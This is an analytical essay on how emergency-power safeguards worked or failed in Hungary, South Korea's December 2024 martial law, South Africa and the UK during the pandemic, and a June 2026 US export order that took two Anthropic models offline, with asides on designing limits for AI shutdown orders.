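Under rules that took effect in November 2022, Hungary's government could declare a state of danger for only 30 days, and each extension needed the approval of two thirds of the members of parliament present. But each extension could last 180 days, there was no limit on their number, and individual decrees no longer needed approval to stay in force beyond 15 days. The rules also dropped an older arrangement under which a defense council that included opposition leaders would have held the main powers in some emergencies.

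Parliament approved one extension after another in nearly identical words. The preambles cited refugees, energy and the economy without explaining why ordinary laws could not deal with them. Poland and the Baltic states, which the war affected more directly, never declared a constitutional emergency over it.

### Buses, taxis and lawsuits

Horváth reviewed the 1,081 emergency decrees the Hungarian government issued between March 2020 and the end of 2024. They made up about a third of all government decrees in that period and departed from 224 acts of parliament. At least a hundred had no discernible link to the pandemic or the war. One cut the sales tax on hop-on hop-off sightseeing buses from 27 to 5 percent, and another blocked the liberalization of taxi fares in Budapest. During the pandemic, an emergency decree let councils permit the burning of garden waste.

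Other decrees helped the government in ongoing disputes. In April 2020 it created a special economic zone in the town of Göd, where the local authorities were opposing an investment by Samsung. In February 2022 it restricted teachers' right to strike shortly before a planned strike. Under the usual rules a court could have decided how much teaching had to continue, but the decree left it nothing to decide. In 2023, when residents of some towns were protesting against planned battery factories, the government allowed public hearings to be held without the public present. Before the 2022 election it also lifted tax secrecy so that a letter signed by Orbán could be sent to parents receiving a refund.

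The law limited decrees to certain subjects, but the list ended with any other matter directly related to the emergency. One permitted purpose was the stability of the national economy, which covers almost any tax or price measure. A law that let officials shut down AI systems to protect economic stability would have the same weakness. Horváth found published government explanations for only 10 of the 1,081 decrees, and the one for the strike decree opened with an attack on earlier governments.

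Some of Horváth's figures also favor the government. Emergency decrees were most common at the start of the pandemic and after the invasion, and by the last nine months of 2024 they made up less than 20 percent of all government decrees. The government was evidently responding to real crises much of the time. It also followed the procedure and got parliament's permission for each extension of the war emergency. Orbán's side could have passed nearly all of these measures as ordinary laws, but decrees were faster and let it avoid public consultation and having to defend each measure in a parliamentary debate.

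The Constitutional Court did little to stop this. It declined to rule on at least three decrees because they had lapsed before it reached them. The governing majority had elected all its members. Another constitutional amendment, which took effect in January 2026, required a two-thirds vote of parliament to authorize the government to override laws for a fixed period (Daily News Hungary, *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect*). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee called this safeguard "largely illusory" in *Same Old, Same Old* (2026), since the government already had a two-thirds majority.

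On February 3, 2026, for example, Hungary's government issued a decree that terminated lawsuits by Budapest and at least three other municipalities over a tax they had to pay to the state. All of them had opposition or independent leaders. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), the Budapest court said two days later that the decree violated judicial independence and that it would refer the matter to the Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice. The court also kept its March hearing on the calendar.

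### After the April 2026 election

Parliament extended the state of danger for the last time in October 2025, voting 127 to 56 to continue it until May 13, 2026. The government argued that the war's effects had "become part of daily life," as quoted in Daily News Hungary's *War emergency to persist in Hungary throughout the 2026 parliamentary elections*, but that could equally be a reason to deal with them by ordinary law. The extension covered the April election, and a minister promised that it would not affect the campaign. Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) noted that the government could in principle use decrees to change election rules, though the Helsinki Committee expert it interviewed did not expect drastic steps.

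Orbán lost the election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won about 71 percent of the seats, according to DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026). Magyar then asked the outgoing government to extend the emergency until May 31. At least 160 decrees were still in force, and without an extension they would all lapse at once. Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026) reports that the outgoing government chose not to extend it.

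At its first sitting on May 9, the new parliament voted 190 to 6 to turn a number of the decrees into law, according to XpatLoop's *State of Emergency in Hungary Continues* (2026). These decrees included fuel price limits and a pause on loan payments for farmers hit by frost or drought. The state of danger ended on schedule four days later. Parliament needed only one sitting, which undercuts the claim that the country could manage such matters only by decree. But members bypassed the normal procedure and had little time to examine what they were making permanent. Years of government by decree had left them to choose between rushing the laws through and legal confusion.

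Magyar's government has kept a different emergency in force. Hungary introduced a "state of crisis due to mass migration" in 2015, under which police can expel people without giving them a chance to seek asylum. In September 2026 the new government extended it to December 31, although the conditions for it are not met, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026). The extension shows that emergency powers can outlast the government that introduced them.

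### Safeguards that could have worked

Germany's best opportunity was in 1930. If a rule had barred dissolving the Reichstag for revoking a decree, the July vote would have stood, and deputies elected in 1928, only 12 of them Nazis, could have served until 1932. Brüning would have had to find a majority or resign. That might have meant months without a budget in a depression, but it would also have pushed the moderate parties to compromise while they still had enough seats for a majority. By March 1933 it was probably too late for any rule to work. A ban on amending the constitution during an emergency would have made the Enabling Act plainly illegal, but the judges and officials needed to enforce it were mostly willing to work with Hitler.

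In India the courts came closest to limiting the abuse. Two more votes on the Supreme Court would have kept habeas corpus available, and judges could then have released at least some of the people detained illegally. A higher threshold in Parliament would have helped less than it seems, because a government that can jail legislators can raise its share of the vote. The upper house's vote of 136 to 33 would have just met even the 80 percent that Ackerman proposes for late renewals. Two more votes against would have brought the share below 80 percent, and at least two opposition members of that house, L. K. Advani and Raj Narain, were in detention. Drafters could address this by requiring a percentage of all members instead of those who vote, or by requiring the release of detained legislators before any vote on an emergency.

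Ackerman's thresholds would have worked better in Hungary, where nobody was jailing deputies. The government won the October 2025 extension with 69 percent of the votes cast, so it would have needed opposition support at the 70 percent stage. The four-fifths rule on fast-tracking did hold it back in March 2020, though only for a week. Giving the opposition a veto is risky in a real crisis, but Hungary's opposition had already offered to grant the powers with a time limit. The Helsinki Committee's proposals would also have helped, especially separate approval for each decree and a short deadline for the Constitutional Court, although a quick ruling does little good if the governing party has chosen all the judges.

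An election removed Orbán's government, as one had removed Gandhi's. Both governments had the means to interfere with the vote, and Gandhi had already postponed one election. An emergency law that bars decrees from changing election dates or rules would protect the one check that ended both emergencies.

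## South Korea, December 2024: a parliament ends martial law overnight

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and the National Assembly voted to end it about two and a half hours later. South Korea's 1987 constitution gives the Assembly that power, and the president has no right to dissolve it. Weimar Germany's parliament had a similar power to revoke emergency measures by simple majority, but the president could dissolve it for doing so.

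### Article 77

Article 77 of the constitution allows the president to proclaim martial law when military necessity or public order calls for troops "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" (English text from the Asia Pacific Forum's website). Under the stronger of the two forms of martial law, the government can take special measures on warrants; freedom of speech, the press, assembly and association; and the powers of the executive and the courts. The National Assembly is not on this list, so martial law gives the army no authority over it.

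The president can declare martial law without a vote but must notify the National Assembly "without delay." If a majority of all its members (151 of 300) then asks for martial law to end, the president "shall comply," according to UNHCR's copy of the constitution. The president cannot block this legislative veto, which is the kind the US Congress lost in *Chadha*.

Martial law continues until the Assembly acts. Because the rule counts all members, not just those present, an absence has the same effect as a vote to continue martial law. A president who wants it to continue therefore has a reason to keep members out.

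The constitution in force in 1980 had a nearly identical clause, and members of the National Assembly planned to meet on May 20 of that year to discuss ending martial law. Troops under General Chun Doo-hwan prevented the meeting by closing the building.

### The night of December 3

Yoon was a conservative, and the opposition Democratic Party held 170 of the Assembly's 300 seats (Asia News Network, *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo*, 2025). The party had cut his budget in committee and repeatedly moved to impeach his officials.

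That evening Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several later testified he told them of his decision and did not ask for their views. At about 10:27 p.m. he declared martial law on live television.

The army's decree took effect at 11 p.m. In its English version, the *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* banned all protests and all political activities, "including those of the National Assembly." Police already at the Assembly's gates let members through for part of the next hour, then closed the compound completely. Some members climbed the walls, and others never got in.

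Special forces began landing by helicopter shortly before midnight. At around 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the special forces commander that the Assembly seemed to be short of a quorum and had told him to "break down the doors, go in and drag out all the people," as translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*.

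Yoon denies giving this order. In his final statement to the appeals court, he argues that the commander told his men at 12:24 to remove members, seven minutes before he and Yoon spoke (최 2026, *윤석열, 2심 최후진술서 "친위쿠데타 아냐…내란죄 될 수 없다"*, a Korean report on the statement). If the times are right, they weaken the commander's testimony about one call, but they do not explain why soldiers were breaking into parliament.

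At about 1 a.m., the members in the chamber voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's People Power Party. A security officer told Park (2026), in *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, that during the vote he was elsewhere in the building, holding on to two soldiers who were pushing past the staff.

The soldiers soon began to leave, but martial law stayed in force for another three and a half hours. Lifting it also required a cabinet meeting, The Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Approves 'Martial Law Lift Proposal'* reported that night. The leader of Yoon's own party called on him to lift it immediately, according to the same newspaper's *Handonghun "President, Please Proclaim the Lift of Martial Law"*. Yoon announced its end at about 4:30 a.m.

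Article 77 sets no deadline for the president to comply and does not forbid a new declaration the next day. Prosecutors alleged in their indictment that, after the vote, Yoon told a commander he could declare martial law a second or third time.

### What the vote depended on

The Assembly ended martial law overnight mainly because the opposition had a majority. Indira Gandhi and Viktor Orbán controlled their parliaments, so a legislative veto would have been useless against them. About ninety of the 108 members of Yoon's party missed the vote, some because they had gathered at party headquarters. If the party had won the 2024 election, the Assembly would probably not have stopped him that night, although a president with a majority would also have had less reason to declare martial law.

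Members also had to reach the chamber. The resolution would have failed if the blockade had kept out 40 more of them. The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had telephoned the national police commissioner six times and that the commissioner ordered the full blockade in response. It also found that the defense minister had told the military's counterintelligence command to locate 14 people, including the Speaker and the party leaders, for possible arrest. In India, the police had made such arrests before most people knew there was an emergency, but Yoon announced martial law on television first, which gave members more time to reach the chamber.

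Broadcasting probably helped in other ways. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, streamed his journey to the Assembly and asked people to join him, and viewers could watch the session live. The decree put the media under military control, but the channels stayed on the air. The Constitutional Court did not discuss the broadcasts in its verdict, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

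The court attributed the speed of the vote to "the resistance of citizens" and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Thousands of people at the gates blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. Inside, staff barricaded corridors with furniture.

The soldiers' "passive" behavior took several forms. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified at the impeachment trial that his superior had ordered him to bring members out of the building, and that he told the reinforcements to wait on the far side of the river, which was close to a refusal. Another officer, following procedure, delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him why they needed to enter restricted airspace. Without that delay, special forces might have reached the chamber before most members did. Many other soldiers moved slowly. Yoon had shared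 his plans with only a small circle, so the troops arrived with little preparation and found themselves facing unarmed civilians.

Not all of the army refused its orders. On the same night Yoon had troops sent to the National Election Commission, where there was no comparable crowd. They restricted access, took the phones of the staff on duty and filmed the computer systems, all without a warrant. This suggests that soldiers' reluctance depended partly on where they were and who was watching. The orders differed too, and soldiers could justify filming a server to themselves much more easily than dragging out a member of parliament.

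Reluctance to carry out orders is still a check, because a president cannot close a parliament alone, though it would weaken if AI systems took over the work of people who might refuse. It is also hard to plan around, because even when drafters make an order plainly illegal, they cannot know in advance whether the officer who receives it will obey.

### Removal and trials

The first attempt to impeach Yoon failed on December 7, when most of his party left the chamber. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him, four more than the required two thirds, and the vote suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court removed him on April 4, 2025, by a unanimous vote of eight justices.

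That step was less secure than the result suggests. Removal takes six votes, and only eight of the nine seats were filled. Two of the eight justices were due to retire on April 18 (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). If the case had run two weeks longer without new appointments, only six justices would have remained, and one vote against removal could have returned Yoon to office.

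Yoon argued that judges could not review a declaration of martial law. The court disagreed. It also decided the question that the US Supreme Court left open in the tariff case, whether there had been an emergency at all, and rejected each of Yoon's reasons for claiming one. The Assembly had proposed 22 impeachments since he took office, but only two impeachment trials were in progress when he declared martial law. The opposition's bills had not taken effect, and the full Assembly had not yet voted on the budget. Suspicions of election fraud did not amount to a crisis. The court said that both sides were to blame for the deadlock and that the Assembly should have compromised more, but that they should have settled it through ordinary politics.

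Yoon also said he had meant martial law only as a warning. The court held that martial law requires an actual crisis and that a president may not declare it "merely in anticipation of a possible crisis," in Hong's translation. That test is sensible for sending soldiers into a capital, but a law on AI shutdown orders could not copy it unchanged, because such an order may be meant to stop a dangerous system before it does any damage. The law would have to specify what evidence of danger justifies an order.

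The main criminal cases over martial law stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Charge against Yoon | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Both sides have appealed |
| Bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation, resisting arrest | 7 years | Final since July 9, 2026 |
| Sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext | 30 years, reduced to 23 on December 4, 2026 | Appeals court ruling |
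| Perjury about the cabinet meeting | Acquitted | Final since November 26, 2026 |

In the insurrection case, the trial court ruled that Yoon had sent troops to the Assembly to paralyze it and arrest leading politicians (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The law allows only death or life imprisonment for leading an insurrection (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). The appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027 (홍 and 이, *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)*, 2026).

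Yoon's seven-year sentence rests partly on his breach of the rule that the cabinet must deliberate before a declaration of martial law. The rule did not stop him that night. In the perjury case, an appeals court thought he had "likely tried to meet the minimum requirements," according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026). But he left out nine cabinet members or told them too late, then falsified a document to hide this. His first final conviction therefore came partly from a procedural breach that prosecutors could prove with attendance and paperwork, while his intentions toward the Assembly are still disputed.

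The drone case is the most worrying for anyone designing emergency laws. The appeals court found that Yoon had approved flights into North Korea to provoke it and create the conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). North Korea did not attack in response. If it had, Yoon would have caused a real emergency, and many members might have hesitated to end martial law during an exchange of fire.

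### Changes to the law

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to bar anyone from hindering members as they enter the building, and to bar soldiers and police from entering without the Speaker's approval (Lee 2025, *South Korea's parliament passes revision to rules governing martial law*). A committee draft set a penalty of up to five years in prison for obstructing members, according to The Asia Business Daily.

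Most of what these rules forbid was already unconstitutional in 2024, and a president willing to break the constitution would presumably break a statute too. The amendment is more useful to the officer at the gate, who no longer has to interpret Article 77 to know that an order is illegal. The prison sentences also give officers a personal reason to care whether an order is legal. The former counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, received ten years on appeal in the drone case.

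Other reforms have made less progress. The Assembly's administration wants members to be able to meet by video from outside the building, which would make a blockade much less effective. But a year after the crisis, more than 12 bills on the subject were still in committee without serious discussion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Year After Martial Law, Legislation to Improve National Assembly Security System*. Remote voting would also be vulnerable, because a government could cut the connection.

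Yoon's abuse of emergency powers has not made it easier to agree on them. On the second anniversary of martial law, his successor as president, Lee Jae-myung, was still promising to revise the constitution (The Korea Times, *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv*, 2026). An amendment needs two thirds of the Assembly and then a referendum, and the People Power Party won enough seats in 2024 to block one. The party's leaders skipped the anniversary ceremony and accused the government of exploiting the event (IANS, *Rival parties trade barbs on second anniversary of martial law declaration*, 2026).

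### Whether the design worked

Yoon is among those who say the Assembly's veto worked. He told the appeals court that he had expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law, and that a president who accepts such a demand cannot be guilty of insurrection. The Constitutional Court had already rejected a similar argument, that martial law had ended too quickly to do harm. If a successful veto excused the president, a president could declare martial law at no personal risk and see whether the Assembly managed to meet.

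A better argument for the design is that Article 77 required only one vote of the Assembly, by simple majority, without the president's signature or a judge's ruling. This clear rule also helped people outside the chamber. Protesters and staff only had to delay the army until 151 members could vote, and after the vote soldiers knew that the law was on the Assembly's side.

But the text probably doesn't deserve most of the credit. An almost identical clause failed in 1980 because troops reached the building first and held it. By 2024 South Korea had decades of democracy behind it and nearly everyone carried a phone, and changes like these seem to explain the different result better than the wording does. The wording mattered because enough people were willing and able to use it.

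Article 77 would be safer if blockading the Assembly made martial law harder to sustain. The previous section's remedy for jailed legislators, counting all members, suits a vote to approve an emergency but not a vote to end one, because absences would then help the president. South Korea could let a majority of those present end martial law, subject to a quorum. It could also make martial law lapse after two or three days unless the Assembly approves it. A president who closed the Assembly would then be blocking the vote he needed to keep his decree in force, and officers who preferred to wait would know when their orders would lose their legal basis.

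## South Africa and the United Kingdom in the pandemic: strict emergency laws left unused

Yoon used an emergency power that South Korea's parliament could cancel with one vote. Many governments can choose among several laws and pick one that needs no such vote. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, South Africa and the United Kingdom both had emergency laws with short deadlines and compulsory votes in parliament. Both governments instead imposed lockdowns under laws with weaker rules.

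### Section 37 of South Africa's constitution

South Africa's apartheid government ruled under states of emergency for much of the late 1980s and detained thousands of people without trial. The 1996 constitution kept the power but limited it tightly. Section 37 (reproduced in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996*) allows a state of emergency only if something such as war, insurrection or a natural disaster threatens the life of the nation and the declaration is "necessary to restore peace and order."

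A South African state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. *Chapter 2*, ICT Policy Africa's copy of the constitution's bill of rights, sets out the majorities required. The first extension needs the support of more than half of all 400 members, and every later one needs at least 60 percent. Each vote must follow a public debate. The rising majority is a milder version of Ackerman's escalating threshold.

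Courts can rule on whether the declaration, any extension of it or any measure taken under it is valid. The government cannot suspend the rights to life and dignity or the ban on torture, and a court must review, within ten days, the detention of anyone held without trial. A bill the South African government (1997) drafted to implement section 37 also let the Assembly disapprove individual regulations.

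### 750 days of ministerial notices

On March 15, 2020, Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, the minister for cooperative governance, declared a national state of disaster under the Disaster Management Act of 2002. A state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister can publish a notice extending it by a month, as often as necessary. Parliament does not vote on the declaration or the extensions.

The state of disaster had 22 such extensions. The last notice, the South African government's *Extension of a National State of Disaster (COVID-19)* (2022), is one sentence long. Its stated reason is the need to "continue augmenting the existing legislation." President Cyril Ramaphosa ended the state of disaster at midnight on April 4, 2022, after 750 days, according to SAnews' *SA exits National State of Disaster* (2022).

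Under section 37, the same period would have required eight votes, seven of them needing a 60 percent majority. The governing African National Congress held 230 of the 400 seats, which was enough for the first extension but ten short of the 240 needed for the others. Opposition parties would probably have supplied those ten votes in mid-2020, though they could have asked for concessions. By 2022 their support would have been much less certain.

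The government still had good reasons for its choice. An epidemic does not obviously disturb "peace and order," so a court might have struck down a state of emergency. A state of emergency also lets the government suspend many rights, whereas in a state of disaster the whole bill of rights stays in force and the government has to be able to justify each restriction in court. South Africans therefore kept more of their legal rights than they might have under section 37, but their elected representatives had less say. Ramaphosa said the disaster declaration had allowed measures that saved countless lives, as reported in DT Next's *South Africa formally ends national state of disaster* (2022).

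Opposition parties failed to persuade the courts that this was unconstitutional. In 2020 the Freedom Front Plus, a small party, argued that the Act contained no safeguards against abuse, according to The Citizen's *FF Plus court challenge to Disaster Management Act dismissed*. DFA, a South African newspaper, reported that the High Court thought the challenge rested on a misconception. The Democratic Alliance, the largest opposition party, brought a separate case. The issues included whether the state of disaster amounted to a state of emergency in all but name and whether Parliament had enough oversight. The Supreme Court of Appeal of South Africa (2024) dismissed the party's appeal, and so did a divided Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of COGTA* (2026).

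Challenges to particular rules were sometimes more successful. In December 2020 the High Court in Cape Town found that a ban on tobacco sales had been unconstitutional, but the government had lifted it about four months earlier.

The Constitutional Court's decision came almost four years after the state of disaster ended, and it left the Act in place. By then the government had already used the Act again, declaring a national state of disaster over electricity shortages in February 2023 and withdrawing it within two months.

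### The Civil Contingencies Act

The United Kingdom's general emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Ministers can use it only if the situation meets three tests, which officials call the "triple lock." An emergency must have occurred or be about to occur, new measures must be necessary because existing law is inadequate or too slow, and the need must be urgent. Each measure must also be proportionate to the problem.

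Ministers can then make regulations without asking Parliament first, and the regulations can even change Acts of Parliament. In return, Parliament gets strong powers over the regulations once they are made. The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which ministers used for England's lockdowns, gives Parliament much weaker powers.

| | Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Public Health Act 1984, urgent procedure |
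|---|---|---|
| Test of urgency | The need is urgent and existing law will not do | The minister declares an opinion that it is urgent |
| Regulations lapse without Parliament's approval after | 7 days | 28 days, not counting long recesses |
| How long they last once approved | 30 days at most, after which ministers must make them again | As long as the minister chooses |
| Can Parliament amend them? | Yes | No |
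| Can Parliament end them after approving them? | Yes, by a resolution of both houses | Only by passing a new law |

The third law was the Coronavirus Act 2020, which Parliament passed in three sitting days and became law on March 25. It covered matters such as sick pay, health staffing and the detention of infectious people. It contained no lockdown power for England, even though Prime Minister Boris Johnson had announced the first lockdown on March 23, the day members of Parliament (MPs) began debating the bill. The government imposed the lockdown on March 26 by regulations under the 1984 Act.

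### Why ministers avoided it

The main reason ministers gave was legal. Michael Gove, a senior cabinet minister, told MPs that the 2004 Act was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue," whereas the government could see the pandemic coming. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025, quotes a similar argument from an official briefing in early March 2020. The peak was probably eight weeks away, which left time to pass a bill, so a court could decide that the urgency test had not been met and strike down the regulations. A bill would also let Parliament debate the powers before they took effect.

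Devolution was also a consideration, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health policies and the 2004 Act would only have required the UK government to consult them. The first ministers of Scotland and Wales told the inquiry that public health law had been the better choice. Johnson came to disagree, and thought one set of rules for the whole country would have been clearer.

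Some of the reasons had more to do with avoiding scrutiny or embarrassment. The officials' briefing said that the 2004 Act would require "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny." Johnson's briefing said that using it would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip." It also recorded that Jacob Rees-Mogg, the minister in charge of government business in the House of Commons, preferred the 2004 Act. On March 19, however, he told the Commons that it would not have worked.

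Another minister, Penny Mordaunt, told a Commons committee that the decision was legal and not political. In a follow-up letter, she said the Coronavirus Act gave "greater legal certainty" and pointed out that regulations under the 2004 Act would have needed approval within seven days and renewal every 30 days. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19* (2020) called it "troubling" that a minister would cite these safeguards as a reason not to use the 2004 Act.

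The committee also rejected the legal argument. The 2004 Act's explanatory notes list an epidemic as a possible emergency, and its tests depend on whether existing law is adequate, not on whether there is time to pass a new one. But the legal question looks less clear-cut than the committee suggested. Two former Supreme Court judges, Lord Sumption and Baroness Hale, pointed to a clause that makes the Act unavailable if ministers already have equivalent powers they can use without serious delay. Both still thought the government should have accepted comparable safeguards.

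That clause causes much of the trouble. Its drafters wanted to reserve very broad powers for a last resort, but it means the government can't use the 2004 Act if any other law is adequate, even one with far weaker safeguards. The more broadly courts read the 1984 Act, the harder the 2004 Act becomes to use. In December 2020 the Court of Appeal read the 1984 Act broadly in *Dolan*, confirming that it authorized a national lockdown and leaving judgments about urgency and proportionality to the minister.

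### Regulations that Parliament saw late

By March 3, 2022 the government had put 582 coronavirus regulations and similar instruments before Parliament, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* (2022). Ministers had signed 535 of them (92 percent) into law before Parliament saw them, and 66 had taken effect by then. These totals exaggerate the problem, because ministers often make routine rules this way and many of these were minor, such as one on charges for plastic bags. A better measure is the 100 instruments that ministers made under the 1984 Act's urgent procedure, which included the lockdowns.

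The Commons first debated the lockdown regulations of March 26 on May 4, 39 days after they took effect. Parliament was in recess for part of that time, but the 2004 Act would have required the government to recall it. When MPs debated a third set of amendments in June, a fourth was already in force, and ministers replaced it before the Commons had debated it.

Some of these measures were not urgent. On May 11, 2020, the government advised people to wear face coverings, yet it still used the urgent procedure to make them compulsory on public transport on June 15. In September it published the "rule of six" 30 minutes before the rule made it a crime to meet in groups of more than six. The inquiry heard that rules changed so often that prosecutors charged some people under versions that no longer applied.

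Governments of other parties behaved in much the same way. The Scottish government, led by the Scottish National Party, used its equivalent procedure once or twice a year before the pandemic and more than 120 times in the two years from March 2020.

Automatic expiry took effect once, when a set of self-isolation rules lapsed because officials forgot to schedule the vote. The government made new rules in January 2022.

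### Votes on the wrong law

The Coronavirus Act had better safeguards. Most of its powers expired after two years unless ministers extended them, ministers had to report every two months, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal count in October 2021. Most of the remaining temporary provisions expired on schedule in March 2022, a better record than the PATRIOT Act's temporary powers had. This was easier because the government had by then lifted its restrictions in England and had little use for the powers.

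But the votes on renewing the Coronavirus Act did not cover the lockdowns. Only 27 of the 582 instruments were made under the Act. Rejecting renewal would have ended a range of support measures and left England's restrictions in force. MPs also had to keep or end all the temporary provisions together.

MPs used the first renewal debate to press for more control over the lockdown rules. On September 30, 2020, the Speaker of the Commons said the government's use of its powers showed "total disregard for the House." The same day the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised votes on significant national measures before they took effect, "wherever possible." This was a real concession, though ministers would decide when a prior vote was possible.

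### What the inquiries concluded

The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) argued that legislatures lend emergency powers to governments, which should return them as quickly as possible. Its main complaint was that ministers could have voluntarily accepted safeguards like those in the 2004 Act but did not. The committee did not think the 2004 Act itself would have solved everything, partly because that Act grants much broader powers than the 1984 Act. It recommended that regulations under the 1984 Act normally expire after three months unless both houses renew them.

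Some scholars doubted that late votes meant much. In a January 2021 publication that the committee quoted, the law professor Tom Hickman wrote that accountability had been "more apparent than real," because nobody knew what would happen if Parliament rejected rules that had already taken effect and been amended by later ones. *Delegated legislation in the pandemic* (Lock and colleagues, 2023) reports a persistent concern that the pandemic fits a longer trend toward government by ministerial regulation.

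The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that ministers had used the urgent procedure too freely, though it took no final view on which law the government should have chosen. It recommended that Parliament normally approve major restrictions before they take effect, and that urgent regulations typically expire within two months. It also asked the government to consider using the 2004 Act for the first weeks of an emergency, while Parliament debates a more specific law. The Commons committee had suggested this in 2020. If the government had used the Act this way in March 2020, Parliament could have had a month or more to examine the Coronavirus Bill, and MPs might have asked why the bill left out the lockdown.

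In its 2026 response, the UK government agreed to review the 2004 Act by March 2027. It committed to much less on parliamentary scrutiny. It said that sunset clauses and reporting duties can be useful, but that the right procedure would be "a matter for the governments at that time," which leaves the next government free to make the same choice.

Stricter rules would probably not have changed the main decisions. Johnson's party had a majority of 80 in the Commons, and the largest opposition party supported the lockdowns, so the government would have won nearly all regular votes. Stricter rules would more likely have led to fewer errors, earlier explanations and more pressure to lift restrictions that were no longer needed. These benefits are modest, but the rules would have been only a small burden in a crisis that lasted two years.

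### Closing off the looser law

In both countries, tight limits on one power gave ministers a reason to use another. US presidents similarly used IEEPA to keep expired export controls in force. A legislature that adds safeguards to an emergency law may therefore only make the executive less likely to use it.

One remedy is to let a government impose certain measures only under the guarded law. But that law may not fit the crisis. If section 37 had been the only legal basis for a lockdown, South Africa might have had no lawful way to impose one, because of the words "peace and order." Strict emergency laws also tend to grant the broadest powers, so forcing a government to use one could give it the right to suspend civil liberties when it only wanted to close restaurants. Somebody also has to decide which measures the restriction covers. UK ministers drew on 140 Acts for their coronavirus rules,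 and most of those Acts also have ordinary uses that nobody would want to subject to emergency procedures.

A legislature could instead attach the same limits to a type of measure, whatever law it rests on. This seems the better approach, because the government could no longer avoid a vote by choosing a different law. For example, any order confining healthy people to their homes could lapse after 30 days unless the legislature votes to keep it. For AI, the rule could cover any order to shut down a widely used model, whether officials relied on a dedicated AI law, export controls or a sanctions emergency. The UK could apply the same rule to its proposed powers over AI.

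If the rule is broad, legislators will face so many renewals that they approve them unread. The inquiry had this risk in mind when it preferred two months to 30 days. If the rule is narrow, officials can design measures that fall just outside it, for example by restricting an AI model's customers instead of ordering the developer to switch the model off. An ordinary statute also cannot stop a later legislature from making exceptions, as France's parliament did when it extended the state of emergency in December 2016. Putting the limits in a constitution would make them harder to set aside, but also harder to correct if they blocked a response the country needed.

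## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The department relied on a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and nobody had declared an emergency. On paper, the order only restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to switch them off, so a rule written only for AI shutdown orders might not have covered it.

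### Eighteen days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company told Reuters officials had also approved its release.

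Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the launch. It required a license "until further notice" for any transfer of either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not.

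Company staff and officials then negotiated almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed offline. On the same day Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners, at the government's request.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments."

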